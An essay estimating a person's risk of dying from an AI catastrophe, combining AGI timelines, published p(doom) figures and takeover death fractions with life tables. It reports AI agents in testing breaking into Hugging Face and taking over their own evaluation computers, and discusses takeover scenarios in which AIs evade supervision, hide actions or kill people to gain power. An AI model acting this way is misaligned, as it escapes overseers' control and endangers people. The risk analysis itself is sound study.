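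For a young person, the date matters less than one might expect from the arguments about it. Raising F(2052) from 47% to 90% in the 2022 calculation lifts the 30-year risk of dying from AI from 3.7% to about 7.1%. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2052, the risk would equal c, which is only 7.9%. Changing the date alone can therefore raise the 2022 result to at most slightly more than double, while estimates of c differ by far more than a factor of two.

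The date matters much more for older people. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, a median arrival date of 2030 implies a chance of about 16% a year from 2027 onwards, and a median of 2050 implies about 2.8%. Combining these chances with British male death rates for 2018–2020 and a c of 7.9% gives the approximate lifetime risks below.

| Age in 2026 | Alive at arrival, median 2030 | Lifetime AI risk, median 2030 | Alive at arrival, median 2050 | Lifetime AI risk, median 2050 |
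|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99% | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 96% | 7.6% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 66% | 5.2% | 20% | 1.6% |

Moving the median arrival date from 2050 to 2030 raises the 20-year-old's lifetime risk by about a quarter, but more than triples the 80-year-old's. Someone who thinks the two medians are equally plausible can average the two risks, which gives the 80-year-old a 3.4% risk.

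If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, nearly all of the 80-year-old's risk comes from the chance that it arrives much earlier. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2050, he would have to live to 104 to see it, and his risk would be close to zero. For old people, the most useful number in the 2023 survey of researchers is the 10% chance by 2027, rather than the 50% chance by 2047.

Victims would also lose more years of life in an earlier catastrophe. A man who is 20 now would lose about 56 years if he died in 2030 and about 37 if he died in 2050. A man who is 50 now would lose about 28 years in 2030 and 12 in 2050. The 20-year-old is almost as likely to be alive in 2050 as in 2030, but he would lose about 50% more years by dying in 2030.

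### Why an earlier arrival may be more dangerous

The table keeps c at 7.9% whenever AGI arrives, although the author of the 2022 calculation expected early arrivals to be more dangerous.

The state of safety research supports him. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He said the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. That would mean relying on AI to work out whether AI can be relied on. Lifland and colleagues say that companies aren't on course to make a superhuman AI researcher that does what its makers intend, and thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

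Security is another reason the date matters. Christiano thinks AI companies protect their systems too poorly to stop safely at a dangerous moment. If a company built a very powerful AI and delayed using it, someone could steal the system, or the methods for building it, and carry on. With more years to improve security, a company that saw its AI going wrong would have a better chance of stopping safely.

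More time helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and companies could instead spend ten extra years making it more capable. How quickly AI improves once it can do its own research may matter as much as the year it gains that ability. A gradual transition starting in 2028 could leave more time to notice and correct mistakes than a sudden one in 2040.

If c is higher for early arrivals, the date matters more than the table suggests, even for the young. For example, suppose c is 15.8% if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 7.9% if it arrives later. The 20-year-old's lifetime risk is then about 11.8% with a median arrival date of 2030 and 7.2% with a median of 2050. For the 80-year-old, the figures are about 8.8% and 2.4%.

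## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The calculations so far have mostly used 7.9% for c, the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Other estimates of the danger range from about one in a million to 99.99%, the figure Axios attributes to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Part of this range exists because the estimates cover different events over different periods, but the remaining disagreement is still very large.

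### What people have estimated

Evan Hubinger's estimate is the best known, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes it as ">10% within the next decade". Some newspapers shortened the period. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives "this decade", although the article itself gives the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) seems to have combined Hubinger's number with a remark by Jacob Coxon, who wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. Shortening the period for a 10% risk from ten years to four raises the yearly risk from about 1.05% to 2.6%.

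Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) confirms his September estimates that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leading to an irreversible loss of control has a 4% chance of happening within one year and a 15% chance within three. He called the numbers "all-things-considered", so they allow for the chance that people slow down or find a solution. The even odds he gave in November assumed that developers build AI as fast as they can, so they don't conflict with these estimates.

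*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) credits Christiano with a much higher estimate, a 20% chance that within a year AI kills or enslaves people or otherwise makes normal life impossible. Wilkins placed the estimate among genuine quotations from Christiano's lecture, but it almost certainly belongs to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, credited it to Shlegeris by 13 November, three days before Wilkins's article, and listed Christiano's 4% and 15% separately. The New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says* also connects Shlegeris with the warning about the coming year. His estimate covers wars and releases of biological weapons that AI might set off, as well as AI takeover.

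Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" usually appear without a time frame. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report, says Hinton called 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate. If his 10–20% refers to the next ten years, the yearly risk is 1.05–2.2%, and if it refers to the rest of the century, the yearly risk is 0.14–0.30%.

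The question most reports quote from the AI Impacts surveys also sets no deadline. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that among 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Headlines turned this into a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*), although the question also covers futures in which people survive but are permanently disempowered.

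Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey, apparently the next in the same series. The researchers' median answer was 10%, with a quarter answering 1% or less and a quarter answering 25% or more. If the wording stayed the same, the median doubled in about a year.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the probability of various disasters and saw one another's reasoning. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3.9%. The Irish Times attributes the 0.38% estimate to both groups, although the experts' figure was about ten times as high. It also gives 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, more than five times the figure for extinction.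 The difference matters to people alive today because they could die in a catastrophe that humanity survives.

Vasco Grilo, a writer in the effective altruism movement, gives one of the lowest estimates. He guesses that the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years is one in a million, and compares this to his own risk of dying from a lightning strike in the same period. His estimate for extinction from AI alone can't be higher than that.

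The table converts each estimate that covers a stated period into a constant yearly risk. If the probability over n years is p, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or other severe disruption from misaligned AI | 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% | 4% |
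| Christiano, September 2026 | The same | 3 years | 15% | 5.3% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | over 10% | over 1.05% |
| Hinton | Extinction from AI | none given | 10–20% | unknown |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% | unknown |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | none given | median 5%, mean 16.2% | unknown |
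| December 2024 survey | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | none given | median 10% | unknown |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity | to 2200 | 30.5% | 0.21% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | to 2100 | median 3.9% | 0.05% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | to 2100 | median 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Grilo | Extinction from any cause | 10 years | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |

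The nine forecasters' estimate implies a yearly risk about a fifth of Hubinger's. Their total figure, which comes from The Irish Times, is three times his, but it covers the period to 2200.

Probably few of these people believe the risk is the same every year. Christiano's two figures, for example, imply a risk of about 5.9% in each of the second and third years. A superforecaster might expect almost no risk this decade and much more in the 2060s.

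Some estimates that sound similar are about much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion.

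### Why c matters more than the date

Most estimates in the table already include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in time, so they can't be used directly as c. Hubinger's 10% is roughly the probability that AGI arrives within the decade multiplied by c. If he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, his c must be over 20%, and if he gives it 90%, over 11%. Because his figure is for extinction, it is already very nearly a ten-year risk of death for anyone who would otherwise survive the decade.

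The tournament estimates need the same adjustment. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, as the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel thinks, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a c of about 0.48%, and the AI experts' 3.9% implies about 4.9%.

The next table gives a young person's risk of dying from AI over 30 years for each value of c. Like the 2022 calculation, it sets d to 1, so the risks in the rows about disempowerment or takeover are too high. One column uses the 2022 timeline, with a 47% chance of AGI within the period, and the other assumes a 90% chance.

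| Source of c | c | Risk if AGI has a 47% chance | Risk if AGI has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.48% | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| Tournament AI experts | 4.9% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| The 2022 calculation | 7.9% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 mean | 16.2% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Christiano's coin flip | 50% | 24% | 45% |

Changing the timeline less than doubles the risk, while moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by about 100. Grilo's estimate would add a row thousands of times lower still. So two people who disagree about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050 may differ much less about a young person's risk than two people who agree on the date but disagree about c.

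### How people arrive at a number

Some people, such as Carlsmith, break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. This makes their reasoning easy to inspect, but small disagreements compound. Four steps at 50% each give a total of about 6%, while four at 70% give about 24%.

For many risks, a forecaster would start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how often things went wrong, as insurers do with house fires. Christiano told his Toronto audience that no such class exists for AI takeover. One could try counting years without a takeover instead. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens next year is 1 in n + 2. That gives about 1.4% a year counting from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI, and about 0.0003% counting from the origin of our species, about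 300,000 years ago. Neither estimate is much use, because none of those years had AI more capable than people.

Analogies have the same weakness, because most of the judgement about risk goes into choosing the comparison. Shlegeris compares the arrival of misaligned superintelligence to Europeans colonising the Americas, which suggests a high risk. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares self-improving AI to biologists' attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, which have failed for seventy years. That suggests the dangerous system may be very far off.

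Surveys collect many people's judgements, which may rest on careful models or on a few seconds of thought. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is "just making a wild guess". A question's wording probably affects the answers too, as it did when AI Impacts asked researchers to predict dates.

Tournaments are meant to improve on this by making people explain their forecasts and respond to one another. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' forecasts hardly converged. Seven people put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. People can usually settle a disagreement about facts by sharing them, so the forecasters probably disagreed about deeper assumptions, such as whether a world with superintelligence would resemble the world before it.

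In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI. More expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13% at the top of the price range compared with 7% at the bottom.

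Chatbots' estimates add very little evidence about the danger. The models were trained on text that includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk himself thinks they are probably repeating what people have written. Getting "about 10%" from several chatbots is therefore not the same as getting several independent opinions.

### What is known about accuracy

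Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, and even in 2100 the outcome may be only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose someone now trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' estimate of 3.9% equally. If the century passes without extinction, that person should still give the experts 49% of their trust, because both groups thought survival was by far the most likely outcome. The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence, since the systems people fear don't exist yet.

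The lack of a catastrophe so far does count against anyone who thought today's AI would already be catastrophic. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano argued in his lectures that the episode followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those exceptions are large, and although the incident makes it harder to believe that AI systems never act together against their operators' wishes, it doesn't show how often such behaviour would grow into a catastrophe.

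Forecasters' shorter-term predictions are easier to check, and many have underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2025 survey, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up, AI solved it about 14 years before the survey's 2040 date.

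An expert who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that people will keep control of AI. But anyone whose low estimate of the danger depended on AGI being far away now has a reason to raise it. Predictions of disaster soon need the same scrutiny, and several can be checked within a few years. A normal September 2027 would not discredit Christiano's 4% estimate from September 2026, though, because even if he was right, a normal outcome was always likely.

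### Whether the worried choose themselves

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers, attend events about the subject and answer questions about it, which can make survey averages much higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience put the probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The Harvard question was about AI development that went ahead unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap.

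In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Few people who consider the subject foolish would have attended, so the median may be too high. The same doubt applies to the estimates of Hubinger, Christiano and Shlegeris, who all work on AI safety.

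The AI Impacts surveys are less vulnerable to selection bias because they invite researchers regardless of their views on the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have made the surveys look less robust than they are, but the results still depend on the small minority who reply.

Self-selection is a good reason to discount safety researchers' estimates, but it can't explain the whole gap between the survey results and Grilo's number. Suppose, for illustration, that the 10% who replied gave an average of 15%, and the other 90% would have given an average of 1%. The average for everyone would then be 2.4%. Even a bias this extreme lowers the estimate only about sixfold, to five times the c of 0.48% that follows from the superforecasters' answer.

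On the other hand, a survey of people who build advanced AI may miss some of the most worried researchers, because those who think it will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it.

### Whether companies gain from alarm

Warnings that AI might end the world may appeal to investors because they imply that the technology is very powerful. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, told The Irish Times she suspects that for some people the forecasts are partly a marketing strategy. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war while racing to build the technology.

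The suspicion is reasonable for executives and the regulation they propose, since rules can keep smaller competitors out. But it explains other cases badly. Coxon made his accusation as he resigned, and said AI company staff are more frightened in private than in public. Christiano says he owns no OpenAI shares, and some readers of his statement thought his new board seat had made him soften his language. The surveyed researchers, most of whom don't run AI companies, gave a mean estimate of 16.2%.

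Commercial interest can bias people towards reassurance too. An employee who calls the company's product deadly may harm sales, attract regulators and lose friends at work. Wilkins asks why anyone who believed these warnings would stay at such a company. Christiano answers that he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. That may be a poor strategy, but it doesn't show that he is insincere. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but the claim can still be true.

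### What outsiders make of the arguments

Someone who can't trust the forecasters can examine their reasons instead, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers set out to do in October 2026. He had joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had just won the Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research, partly because he feared extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position but hoped readers would take the problem more seriously.

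In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people. He now thinks well-informed people answered objections like his long ago. One such answer, in Christiano's statement, is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent that is good at getting reward may have reason to seek resources, avoid supervision and hide what it has done. Such an agent could harm people whether or not this counts as wanting something.

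Klainerman, also a mathematician, calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. He argues that today's systems improve at goals people set for them, and that nobody has explained how that process would invent something like calculus or general relativity, let alone keep inventing at an accelerating pace. This is a serious objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to forecasts of AI catastrophe in general, because an AI could do great harm by using existing ideas to hack, deceive people or design a virus.

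Another sceptic, the AI researcher and author Gary Marcus, thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon, according to Antena 3. By contrast, Soares argues in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. His claim is conditional on someone building it. A low forecast can likewise assume that governments will step in, as a reader of Hanania pointed out, so using that forecast to argue that governments should do nothing would be circular.

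### Whether the estimate needs error bars

Readers of the 2022 calculation argued about whether its risk of death from AI should have error bars, as measured quantities usually do. The argument against them was that a probability already expresses uncertainty. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads doesn't need to add "plus or minus 20%", because the 50% already describes what they don't know.

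The reply is right for a single decision. Suppose a person thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters' c of 0.5% is the better estimate and a 25% chance that 25% is. Their own c should be 0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 6.6%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the worried side is right. This is why Véliz's argument doesn't support her conclusion. She thinks that estimates vary so widely because forecasters are clueless, and also that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but someone who is truly clueless can't be confident in 0.38% either.

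Averaging the estimates makes the result sensitive to extreme opinions. The 2023 survey's mean is more than three times its median because some researchers gave very high numbers. Averaging is correct for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, but few people think that, and a few careless answers of 90% can raise the mean a lot. The median avoids this problem, but only by ignoring how worried the most worried respondents are.

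Error bars convey something that a single number leaves out. If a life table gives 1,000 young men a 5% chance of dying over 30 years, about 50 of them will die, whereas a 5% chance of extinction from AI means that AI kills either all of them or none. The AI estimate is also much less stable, because new evidence could change it within weeks, while death rates from heart disease change slowly. Earlier in 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, or 4.2% a year. By November he gave a 20% chance of severe disruption, a broader event, within a single year.

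## How many people a catastrophe would kill

The 2022 calculation in effect set the death fraction, d, to 1. But many people might survive the loss of power that Carlsmith's estimate describes, so the calculation needs an estimate of d.

People easily confuse losing control of AI with everyone dying. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced Daniel Kokotajlo in November as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expects misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with their makers', to be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down a lot, but doesn't think everyone will probably be dead.

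### Christiano's breakdown of "doom"

Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* that in 2023 Christiano told a podcast there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. That year he also published separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and other lasting harm, largely because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. Except for the takeover figure, these probabilities cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall in that period too.

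| Outcome | Probability | Of which most people die |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage to humanity's future | 15% | none |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

On these figures, a takeover has an even chance of killing most people. Across all the outcomes included in Christiano's 46%, the chance is 20 out of 46, or about 43%, so treating the 46% as a risk of death would overstate that risk more than twofold.

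Christiano used "most people" to mean more than half of humanity. His measure differs slightly from d, because it leaves out an event that kills 40% of people and counts one that kills 60% in full. He said the two were fairly close in his estimates. He also warned that his numbers were rough and could move between 33% and 66% from one day to the next.

Two people's p(doom) can therefore differ much more than their estimates of the risk of death. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Christiano's p(doom) of 46% is almost four times Buterin's, but his 20% chance of mass death is only about twice Buterin's 9% chance of extinction. The estimates don't cover exactly the same periods and events, but most of the gap in p(doom) comes from futures that Christiano counts as disasters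 but that most people survive.

In his November 2026 lecture, Christiano again treated death as likely but not certain, and gave no new fraction. A week later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%. If his 2023 ratio still holds, the risk of death in that year is around 5%.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people now living, on average. He guesses that it would cause extinction 25% of the time and kill an average of about 35% of people in the other 75% of cases, which adds roughly 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

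Greenblatt counts some things as death that a doctor wouldn't, such as an AI rewiring people's brains so that they approve of it. His 50% also leaves out takeovers in which AIs get their power through deals with people and mostly keep their side of the deal. Carlsmith's estimate includes AIs that gain control largely by peaceful means, so multiplying it by Greenblatt's 50% probably overstates the risk of death.

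Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leaves no humans alive within 300 years. If AIs sterilised everyone but let them live out their lives in comfort, humanity would go extinct without anyone now living dying early, so extinction doesn't always mean a d of 100%.

### Killing to win power or keep it

AIs might kill people because doing so would help them take over. According to BetaKit, Christiano said in his second lecture that more powerful AI could create new weapons and seize robots and other infrastructure. If an AI could take over only by crippling governments, a pandemic might improve its chances.

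Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without mass killing. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people before any AI succeeded. A larger number of rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one would gain from a massacre. Safety measures that only postponed a takeover could still save lives if they prevented the earlier failed attempts.

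But an AI would also have reasons not to kill people. It might need human allies during the transition, and it would need people to run power stations and chip factories until it had enough robots. If a pandemic killed the engineers, the AI's computers could stop running.

After a takeover, AIs might still see people as a threat. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might kill people rather than leave clever opponents who could build rival AIs. This is a good argument about an AI that is strong enough to take over but could still lose power. An AI that nobody could resist would have gentler options, such as confiscating every advanced chip and monitoring the factories. A reply to his post gave a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions.

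Greenblatt guesses that AIs would kill about 25% of people on average to gain or keep power, with a 5% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that the AIs' industrial growth hasn't already wiped everyone out. He says the AIs could kill most people or almost nobody.

He also considers AIs that want to kill people for its own sake, perhaps because people featured so heavily in their training that the AIs developed strange preferences about them. He thinks this is unlikely, and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

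### An environment people can't live in

AIs could also kill everyone as a side effect of industrial growth. If they controlled the whole economy and expanded it as fast as possible, their industry could boil the oceans or consume the living world for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks people would then die unless the AIs had a reason to keep them alive.

However, he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, most of which are in space. An AI that cared even very slightly about human survival might accept that loss. Such slight concern would do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when sparing them might cause the takeover to fail.

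Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least this slight motive at about 85%, but he sees about a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, for three reasons. An impatient AI might see even a month's delay as a significant loss. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any AI that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AIs might never act on the motive, just as companies rarely do a good job of something they care about only a tiny amount.

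The objection about impatience is weaker than it looks, because impatient AIs would be less likely to attempt a takeover. They would gain less from power that took years to win, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

Greenblatt lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20% to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care about people much more than slightly. He puts the chance that the motive exists at 85%, and the chance that it is enough if it exists at 85%, which gives a 72% chance of both. He then allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and concludes that industrial growth has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. He estimates that industrial growth would kill about 30% of people on average.

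Survival might not be pleasant. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter on a ruined planet, and the shelter would take more than keeping digital copies of their brains. Greenblatt counts a person who agrees to be copied this way as alive. For someone who doesn't think a copy of their brain would be them, d would be higher.

### Whether AIs would care enough

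Of Greenblatt's guesses, the 85% affects his result most. A reader of the notes accepted his reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, Greenblatt's method gives a d of about 90%.

The reader gave only about a 1% chance that AIs would acquire such a preference in training. Making an AI care about actual people, rather than something that looks like satisfied people, would take a great deal of successful safety work. The reader argued that if developers had managed that, there would probably have been no takeover.

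Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly take over and still care a little about people. In a 2023 discussion he said that the probability of human survival depends mainly on AIs having this small amount of concern, and that either ordinary morality or messy, complicated values could produce it. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still give it some reluctance to kill. Ruling this out means assuming that training either works well enough to prevent a takeover or leaves the AI with no concern for people. Human upbringing, at least, often has mixed results, and many people who steal wouldn't commit murder.

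Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, disagreed in their conversation with Patel about how well powerful AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. This apparent niceness is better evidence about c than about d, because it makes a takeover less likely, but if one happens anyway, training will have failed somewhere and the niceness may have been superficial.

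Trade could also give AIs a reason to spare people. An AI that expanded into space might meet aliens who cared what had happened to humanity and would reward it for keeping people alive. Greenblatt also includes "acausal trade", in which the AI and the other party never make contact, but the AI expects the favour to be returned because each can work out what the other would do. The reader gave aliens 5–10%, and doubted that aliens would mind the loss of these particular humans if they could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, and relying on aliens to protect people would be unwise.

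Another critic, who expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover, disputes the assumption that AIs would calmly weigh the consequences of their actions. A misaligned AI might make a discovery that upset its whole understanding of the world, and turn on people even at great risk to itself. If AIs can be this erratic, the fact that sparing people would take few resources offers less protection.

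Greenblatt says that whether 25% or 90% of people would die shouldn't change much about what his readers do, since a takeover would be terrible even if everyone lived. But the difference changes one person's risk of death almost fourfold. With the 2022 timeline and Carlsmith's figure for loss of power, the 30-year risk is about 1.0% if d is 25%, and 3.5% if d is 90%. Disagreement about c produces a much wider range, about a hundredfold.

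### Disasters that leave survivors

Estimates of takeover and extinction also leave out some ways that AI could kill people. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills 30% of humanity adds 3 percentage points to an average person's risk of death (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03), the same as a 3% chance of extinction.

The average person's risk of dying in a catastrophe depends as much on the share of people it would kill as on its probability. Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, a Romanian news report, describes a fictional exercise in which an engineered pandemic, made with the help of AI, kills 60 million people, about 0.7% of the world's population. Even if such a pandemic were certain, it would add less to the average person's risk than a 1% chance of extinction.

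Disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would add much more. The table uses forecasts for this century made by 2023 on Metaculus, a public prediction site. The last column assumes that a disaster in the middle range kills half of humanity on average and that one in the top range kills everyone. It ignores the chance that a person dies of something else first.

| Cause | Chance of killing 10–95% of people | Chance of killing over 95% | Average person's risk of death |
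|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Nuclear war | 9.2% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.7% | 0.9% | 5.2% |

These forecasters thought AI was about 19 times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone, but their forecasts imply that the average person's risk of dying is 1.7 times as high from AI as from nuclear war. The 1.7 figure assumes that disasters in the middle range would kill half of humanity. If they killed a quarter, it would be about three. The forecasts are old and come from volunteers, so these ratios are more useful as an illustration than as measurements.

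For this reason, the author added a note to his 2022 calculation saying he found it much more plausible that a future biological catastrophe would kill 10–50% of the world's population than all of it. He also wrote that readers shouldn't treat the post as an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophes.

Even if the probability of an AI takeover were zero, some of the risk of dying in a war or pandemic would still come from AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AIs could overthrow governments by force, but considers poorly controlled AI a large-scale threat, especially in military settings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* considers it unlikely that AIs will act on motives of their own, but warns that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI that isn't autonomous.

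Only the increase in the risk of death that AI causes should count. Suppose a pandemic would kill 30% of humanity, and AI raises the chance of it from 2% to 5%. The average person's risk of dying in it rises from 0.6% to 1.5%, so AI is responsible for 0.9 percentage points. Death certificates would list the virus, and a table of causes of death could reasonably put those deaths under either AI or pandemics.

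In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI. Events other than a takeover accounted for 9 of those 20 percentage points.

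## Comparison with ordinary causes of death

For an American five-year-old, a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next ten years would exceed the risk of dying from all other causes combined. For a 75-year-old, it would add little to the risk of death, because ordinary risks are more than 250 times as high at 75 as at five.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the latest official American figures. At 2024 death rates, 99,344 of every 100,000 newborns reach age five and 99,202 reach 15, so a five-year-old's chance of dying within ten years is 142 in 99,344, or 0.14%.

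### The break-even risk over ten years

The break-even risk is the probability of AI catastrophe at which AI is as likely to kill someone as an ordinary cause, or as all ordinary causes together. If a catastrophe that would kill everyone is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, the break-even risk for all ordinary causes together equals a person's ordinary ten-year risk of death. For a 30-year-old, that is 1.6%.

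The AI risk needed to match the leading single cause of death is lower than the risk needed to match all causes combined. Heart disease caused 22.2% of American deaths in 2024 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*). Among young adults, accidents are the leading cause and account for a larger share of deaths, partly because the official category includes drug overdoses. The table therefore assumes that the leading cause accounts for roughly 20–40% of deaths at each age. The last two columns give the total chance of dying if AI adds a 1% or a 10% risk of extinction.

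| Age | Ordinary risk of death within ten years | Leading ordinary cause | Total with a 1% AI risk | Total with a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 0.03–0.06% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 0.3–0.7% | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 1.1–2.2% | 6.5% | 15.0% |
| 75 | 37.5% | 7.5–15% | 38.2% | 43.8% |

A 1% risk of death from AI multiplies the child's chance of dying by eight. A 10% risk, close to Hubinger's estimate, lowers the 75-year-old's chance of reaching 85 only from 62% to 56%.

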